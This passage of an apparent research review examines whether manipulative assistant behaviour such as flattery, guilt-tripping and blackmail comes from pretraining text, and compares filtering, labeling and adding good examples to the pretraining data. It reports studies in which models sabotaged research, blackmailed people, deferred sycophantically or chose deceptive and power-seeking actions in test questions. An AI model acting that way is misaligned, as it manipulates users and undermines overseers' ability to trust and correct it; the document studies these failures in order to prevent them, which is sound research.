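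Pretraining text is also a mixture, with threats and flattery in some contexts and ordinary writing in most others. A finished assistant could therefore be polite in every standard test and still threaten someone in a situation that resembles a thriller. But Dubiński and colleagues created the misbehavior by fine-tuning, so their experiments show how masking can work but don't show that manipulation inherited from pretraining is masked.

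*Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) is closer to a test of inheritance, because the misaligned text was part of its models' pretraining data. The share of misaligned text rose over the course of pretraining for some models and was balanced for others. After fine-tuning on purely aligned examples, both kinds of model wrote almost only aligned text. But when the researchers used prompts designed to elicit misaligned completions, the models with balanced pretraining assigned those completions a higher probability, so the same fine-tuning had left more of the old behavior in them.

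### Other characters and internal traces

Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged research more often when the AI in the scenario had another name, so its good behavior depended partly on being Claude. Models' reports about their values show a related gap. Kutasov and colleagues asked models trained on documents about the constitution what Claude thinks and, separately, what they themselves think. The answers differed, even in Claude Opus 4.5. Some of the training had apparently taught the models about a character called Claude without fully making them that character, though their answers about themselves were not necessarily manipulative.

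Post-training also seems to leave characters other than the Assistant in place. Lu and colleagues compared how the base and finished versions of Gemma 2 represent a large set of roles and found that the main differences between roles lay along nearly identical directions in both versions. Both versions were given the same text, written by the finished model, which may have made them look more alike. The finding still fits their view that post-training moves a model to the Assistant but "only loosely tethers" it there.

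The steering experiments with persona vectors from pretraining suggest that representations of manipulation also survive later training, so an aligned model keeps what it would need to play a manipulator. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found that training on narrow misbehavior strengthened features for deception and manipulation in four open models. When they strengthened a single feature by hand in an aligned model, up to 62% of its answers became misaligned. They also searched a million web documents from a pretraining corpus for the sources of these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

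A more direct attempt at removal is to delete the weights responsible. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026), researchers used examples of sycophancy to select weights, then pruned them. The pruned models changed fewer answers under user pressure, including on a new dataset and with new strategies of influence. The user's opinion also shifted the models' probabilities less, so the models were not just holding their answers more firmly.

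Other abilities mostly survived the pruning, but the models also learned less from credible sources. Sycophancy seems to rely on some of the same mechanisms as the useful ability to accept a correction. Removing all deference would therefore make the assistant worse, and developers may have to settle for teaching the model when to defer.

### Evidence against a simple mask

Huang and Cai measured patterns of yielding and found that a base model's pattern predicts little of the finished model's, which counts against the idea that later training simply hides the original pattern. This could be because most base models had no stable pattern to pass on, but K2-Horizon's pattern persisted from one mid-training checkpoint to the next and still predicted little of the finished model's. Post-training had replaced that pattern, or at least changed it beyond recognition. Nobody seems to have tested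 whether the old pattern returns after further training.

When a model behaves badly in a new context, post-training may have created the behavior rather than hidden it. In tests by Yao and colleagues, finished models abandoned 12% to 52% of their correct answers when the user's wrong suggestion came with the question, and many more when it came after they had answered. Base models mostly gave in less often than finished models in the second case, so post-training had probably created much of the problem. A developer who had tested only the first case might instead conclude that post-training had hidden an inherited disposition.

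The answer therefore differs by behavior. Deference to a claim in the prompt is the behavior most likely to be hidden rather than removed, because post-training mostly makes models firmer without reducing the claim's influence. Giving in to a bare objection seems to come mostly from post-training, so there is little inherited behavior to hide. For blackmail, the training method matters most, because examples of refusal suppressed it narrowly, while reasons and advice had wider effects.

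If unrelated training pulls a model back toward pretraining, as elasticity predicts, blackmail should become more common and capitulation rarer. Researchers could test this by fine-tuning a finished model on tax questions and measuring the change in both behaviors. If both became more common, general damage to the safety training would be a more likely cause than a return to the habits of human text.

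## Can changing the pretraining data prevent manipulative dispositions?

Changing the pretraining data can make a model less likely to choose harmful actions, and much of the effect can survive post-training. Adding examples of good behavior has worked better than removing examples of bad behavior. But the experiments so far dealt with abusive language, dangerous requests and text about AI. None targeted flattery or guilt-tripping between people, so it is still a guess that the approach would work for manipulation learned from human writing.

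### Four ways to change the data

Take the manager's poem again, and suppose that 70% of the replies in the training text praise it although it is bad. A developer who wants a more honest model has four main options:

- Filtering: delete the flattering replies before training.
- Labeling: keep every reply but put a marker in front of it that means "good" or "bad". The model learns to write both kinds, and the developer later starts each output with the "good" marker.
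- Adding good examples: mix in many new replies that are kind but honest.
- Synthetic document training: finish pretraining, then continue for a while on generated documents, such as stories about an AI that gives honest opinions.

Filtering and labeling both need a classifier that recognizes flattery. Say it catches a share R of the flattering replies and wrongly flags a share F of the honest ones. If q is the original share of flattery, the share among the replies that pass as good is

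q′ = q(1 − R) / (q(1 − R) + (1 − q)(1 − F))

With q = 0.7 and F = 0.05, a classifier that catches 90% of the flattery reduces its share to 20%, and one that catches half reduces it to 55%. A filtered model and a labeled model that starts from "good" would both learn roughly whatever share remains, so labeling doesn't compensate for a poor classifier.

Training a classifier to identify manipulative text is a serious problem. Carroll and colleagues point out that manipulation is hard to filter because it can be subtle. A mother who writes "Don't worry about me, I'll manage" may be guilt-tripping her child or simply offering reassurance.

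Adding examples to the training data doesn't require finding every bad example already there. Wei and colleagues used this approach to reduce sycophancy, though in fine-tuning rather than pretraining. They built prompts from 17 public datasets so that whether a claim was true was independent of the user's opinion of it, and they left out claims the model couldn't already label correctly as true or false.

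The same idea could work in pretraining. In the canola example, the predicted rate of "stop" ranged from 42% to 78% depending on the user's opinion. If new conversations made up half of all such conversations, and the answer in them was "stop" 60% of the time whatever the user believed, the range would shrink to between 51% and 69%. But the model might learn to tell the new conversations from the old ones and keep deferring to the user wherever the text looks like a forum.

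### Labeling and rewriting harmful text

Labeling harmful text during pretraining goes back to *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023). They trained models with 124 million parameters on 3.3 billion tokens. For one of their three tasks, a classifier scored every sentence for toxicity, which includes insults, profanity and threats. The models' unprompted writing had an average toxicity score of 0.0011 when they were trained with labels, compared with 0.0141 after ordinary pretraining.

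Filtering was competitive, but on the other two tasks, avoiding personal information and badly formatted code, it reduced general ability more than any other method. Using labels from the start also helped, since models that had ordinary pretraining for the first half of the data and labels for the second half never matched those that had labels throughout. Even the best models remained vulnerable. When another language model searched for prompts that would trigger the unwanted behavior, their scores for it kept rising over ten rounds.

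A toxicity classifier would be a poor tool against most manipulation. Korbak and colleagues define a toxic comment as one likely to make people leave a discussion, whereas flattery and guilt trips often make people stay.

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) combined labels with rewriting. They scored web pages for harmfulness and had a language model rewrite harmful ones with an explanation of what was wrong. For instance, a caption for a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains to a child what happened. They turned the worst pages into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a request, and then turned those dialogues into short texts on ethics.

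They tested models with 1.7 billion parameters after safety training and then a round of unrelated training on school mathematics. The share of harmful requests that succeeded was:

| Pretraining data | Successful harmful requests |
|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest pages | 43.8% |
| With rewritten pages | 33.6% |
| With refusals as well | 25.1% |
| With texts on ethics as well | 20.0% |

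The team also inserted a warning marker into harmful passages, then had the finished model avoid wording that made the marker likely to come next. This lowered the rate to about 8%, while introducing the marker only in fine-tuning left it at about 30%. All the models had looked almost equally safe before the mathematics training, so the pretraining data mattered most after unrelated training had weakened the safety training.

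Maini and colleagues explain the most surprising number, the 43.8%, by saying that a model with no exposure to unsafe patterns doesn't learn how to respond to them. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), including several of the same researchers, began with safe pages only and added the rewritten material and refusals after 0%, 20% or 60% of pretraining, or never. With ordinary sampling, the base models that received these additions from 20% or 60% onward were the safest, and those that had only safe pages were the least safe.

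Both studies measure whether a model complies with a harmful request, but a model could refuse to write a scam letter and still guilt-trip its own user. Rewriting pretraining data might still work well against manipulation, because some human writing already pairs manipulative text with criticism of it. For example, an advice column that quotes a mother-in-law's guilt-tripping letter and explains why it is unfair gives the model both an example of a guilt trip and a reason not to write one.

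### Pretraining on text about AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether models behave the way AIs behave in their training text. They compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each with about 500 billion tokens of pretraining and 50 billion of mid-training. The data differed only in what they contained about AI:

- Default: ordinary web text, with whatever it happens to say about AI.
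- Filtered: a list of keywords removed text about AI or about other intelligent beings that behave badly. It flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data, and the team filled the gap with other pages from the same corpus.
- Bad examples added: generated documents, about 1% of the total, in which an AI takes a harmful action.
- Good examples added: the same amount of text, in which an AI faces such a choice and behaves well.

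The keyword list was deliberately crude. For example, it filtered out a podcast transcript that was mostly an advertisement for a free networking course.

The test had 4,174 questions, each with two possible actions. In one question, an AI sees that another system has gained influence through persuasion techniques that sometimes mislead users, and must decide whether to use them too. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the questions from articles, podcasts and a textbook on AI safety. Each of the 2,671 questions based on articles and podcasts had about 2,800 generated documents of each kind. The 1,503 textbook questions had no generated documents, so they test whether the effect carries over to new situations.

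The team then gave all four models the same supervised fine-tuning and preference training. The models chose the harmful action at these rates, where the last two columns come from tests with a prompt that called the model helpful, honest and harmless:

| Data | Base, article questions | Base, held-out questions | Post-trained, article questions | Post-trained, held-out questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
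| Default | 44.7% | 39.6% | 33.5% | 31.3% |
| Filtered | 30.9% | 21.7% | 27.7% | 23.1% |
| Bad examples added | 50.8% | 40.1% | 20.9% | 14.5% |
| Good examples added | 9.2% | 5.9% | 9.3% | 7.1% |

In the base models, good examples reduced harmful choices from 45% to 9%, while filtering reduced them only to 31%. Bad examples raised the rate to 51%, but not on the held-out questions. Filtering probably helped less than good examples because it leaves the model with little information about what an AI does in a difficult situation. The good examples supply that information, and they often describe the harmful option along with the AI's reasons for rejecting it.

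After post-training, the rates on the article questions were 34% for the default model and 9% for the model with good examples. Post-training did not improve the second model further, and its rate rose to 13% without the prompt. Tice and colleagues suspect that the safety examples in post-training were a poor match for these questions, since they were mostly about refusing dangerous or toxic requests, not about deception or seeking power.

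The good examples also worked when they were added only at the end of pretraining. The team continued training the default base model on a final billion tokens, half of them good examples. This reduced harmful choices to 1% before post-training and 9% after it, with about a tenth as much added text. A developer could therefore try the method on an existing base model instead of training a new one.

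The effect seems fairly durable. After another 728 million tokens of training on Python code and multiple-choice questions, the rates were about the same as they had been after post-training, and the models showed no sign of the elasticity that Ji and colleagues describe. But good examples did not protect the models against emergent misalignment. Fine-tuning on bad medical, financial or sports advice made all four broadly misaligned.

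The average score across seven standard ability tests fell from 49% to 45% with good examples throughout training, and to 47% when they came late. Scores fell more on some tests, from 85% to 74% on easy science questions and from 66% to 55% on physical common sense. Neither of these two drops appeared when the team added the same examples to filtered data, though mathematics scores got worse. Each condition had only one training run, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

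### The model that improved on bad examples

After post-training, the model with bad examples throughout its training chose the harmful action 21% of the time, compared with 34% for the default model. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make that behavior easier for post-training to target. The generated documents also discussed the alternative to whichever action the AI took, so the bad examples contained a good deal of information about behaving well, which may be another reason for the difference.

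Neither explanation would justify adding bad examples on purpose. The base models chose the harmful action 67% of the time when the team added bad examples only in mid-training, and 73% when it added them only at the very end. After post-training, the rates were 42% and 43%, still worse than the default. The model with bad examples throughout had also begun to improve during mid-training, while bad examples were still in its data, and the team has no clear explanation for this. The surprising result might not appear again with a different random seed.

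### How much this says about manipulation

A model that picks the honest answer in a two-option question may still flatter a user who pastes in a poem. The questions cover sycophancy, but the rates above combine all topics. The closest separate measure of manipulation is a personality test that includes Machiavellianism. The base model with good examples scored lower on Machiavellianism than the default model, but post-training removed most of the differences between the models.

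The default model's 34% is also a weak baseline. The finished 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 models, trained without the added documents, scored 8% and 13% on the same questions with the same prompt. They differ in many ways from the models in the study, but their scores suggest that better ordinary training can achieve much of what the good examples did.

The larger gap is that filtering out text about AI leaves in text about manipulative people. It removes the fictional computer that threatens its crew, but not the salesman, the jealous husband or the employees eager to please their manager. If an assistant's guilt trips come from human characters, this filter should barely reduce them. Adding examples of good behavior might still help, because they could make the Assistant less likely to resemble those characters, whatever else is in the corpus.

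### Documents about a well-behaved AI

The closest evidence on behavior under pressure comes from Kutasov and colleagues, who trained a model on synthetic documents to prevent blackmail. They believed that Claude had fallen back on its pretraining prior, so they tried to change that prior. They trained a base model on the documents and then gave it a small amount of ordinary chat training. They gave a comparison model only the chat training.

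They began with 14 million tokens of stories, a tiny amount next to the trillions in pretraining. For each story, they gave a base model Anthropic's constitution for Claude and a title, and had it write about an AI that lives by those principles. The stories didn't target blackmail or the other situations in the tests, but they clearly reduced misbehavior on those tests.

A larger set added documents about the constitution, written in the style of ordinary web text. Claude listed about a hundred document types, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts, then divided them into several thousand subtypes and drafted documents for each. Another instance of Claude rewrote the drafts. With a large mix of these documents and stories, the rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%. The whole reduction can't be attributed to the stories alone, but in other comparisons, adding about 12,000 stories to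 the documents cut misbehavior by a further factor of 1.3 to 3.

Those 12,000 stories were meant to show good mental health. Their characters set boundaries, handle self-criticism and stay calm in difficult conversations, and the narration describes what they feel and why they act. The stories seem relevant to other kinds of manipulation besides blackmail, since a character who takes rejection calmly has less reason to guilt-trip anyone. However, the team reports no test of guilt-tripping or flattery, and it isn't sure which qualities of the stories matter.

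Models learned the contents of the constitution better from documents than from the same information written as questions to the Assistant and its answers. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that a model picks up facts from documents in pretraining, whereas unfamiliar claims in a chat might also teach it that the Assistant makes things up. The benefits of the documents also lasted through reinforcement learning on harmlessness tasks.

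It is less certain that the stories worked by correcting the model's picture of AI. The comparison model had no extra documents, so the experiment can't separate the effect of good AIs from the effect of reading more stories in which people behave decently. And Tice and colleagues got much worse results from two sets of fiction than from documents about the specific dilemmas in the test. One set added a loyal AI companion to public-domain novels such as *Huckleberry Finn*, and the other consisted of stories they wrote about a virtuous character who was often not the protagonist.

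The two results may be compatible. Much of a novel is plot and scenery, and a small model may not apply a story about a friendly companion on a raft to a question about oversight. Anthropic's stories centered on how the AI makes decisions, and its models were probably more capable. The blackmail test is also itself a dramatic story.

### What a model loses if it cannot recognize manipulation

A developer who removed all manipulation from the pretraining corpus might get an assistant that seldom guilt-trips anyone but can't warn users about manipulative people. If a user pastes in a message from her boyfriend that reads "If you loved me, you wouldn't need your friends," a helpful model has to recognize the tactic. A model also needs this ability to check its own drafts for pressure or to label training data for the next model.

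In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) made a related case against filtering abusive text. They trained models with about a billion parameters on the same clean web text plus posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum notorious for abuse, which made up between 0% and 25% of the data. Base models trained on more 4chan posts wrote more toxic text but were also better at detecting toxicity. Simple classifiers could also identify toxicity from these models' activations more accurately.

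The team then steered the models away from toxicity. Training on some 4chan posts made toxicity easier to suppress. As the share of these posts rose, the steered models became less toxic at first, then more toxic again at the highest shares. Li and colleagues included the 25% mix to find the point where adding more posts stops helping, and they advise against using that mix.

Their explanation is that a model has to fit more features into its activations than it has dimensions, so a rare feature ends up sharing its direction with others. They measure this entanglement by the largest overlap between the feature's direction and any other:

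E(i) = max |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other features j

Each direction vector v has length 1. Suppose the directions for guilt-tripping and for expressing disappointment overlap by 0.8. Subtracting 5 units of guilt-tripping then also removes 4 units of disappointment, and the model can no longer write a plain "I'm sorry you can't come". With an overlap of 0.2, the same subtraction removes only 1 unit of disappointment. In a toy model, adding more data for the rare feature sharply reduced entanglement.

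This result supports keeping some bad text in the pretraining data, but only weakly supports adding more. Manipulation is probably common enough in ordinary text for a model to learn a usable direction for it. Olmo 3 already had one for sycophancy after 0.22% of its pretraining, though no one had added sycophantic text. The study also measured toxicity, and its result may not carry over to manipulation, because toxicity often shows in single words, while the same sentence can be a guilt trip or an honest complaint.

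Filtering makes more sense for narrow material. Tice and colleagues suggest it for text that could help a model evade oversight, such as detailed descriptions of how developers monitor its reasoning, and they cite work in which careful filtering prevented models from learning particular technical subjects. A developer could similarly remove manuals for romance scams. Filtering makes less sense for manipulation as a whole, because novels, family letters and forum arguments are full of it. Labels and commentary suit such text better, because the examples stay in the data and the model learns what is wrong with them.

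### The missing experiment

No study seems to have filtered or labeled flattery, guilt-tripping or coercive dialogue between people in a pretraining corpus and then measured how the model treats its users. Yang and colleagues recommend starting with the training data, but they didn't test this advice by training a model on altered data.

Such a study could train five models on human text. The first would be trained on the unchanged text, the second on the text without its manipulative passages, the third on the text with those passages labeled, and the fourth on the text with commentary added to them. The fifth, a control, would be trained on the text with an equal amount of randomly chosen material removed instead. The researchers would count flattery and pressure in replies to neutral prompts, before and after post-training, and test separately whether each model can detect manipulation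 in other people's messages.

Getting the classifier right is harder than paying for the computing power. Tice and colleagues estimate that each of their models cost about $35,000 to train from start to finish, so five would cost about $175,000, before any repeats. But if the classifier missed the subtler half of the manipulation and the filtered model still flattered people, nobody could tell whether the flattery came from the text it missed or from another source.
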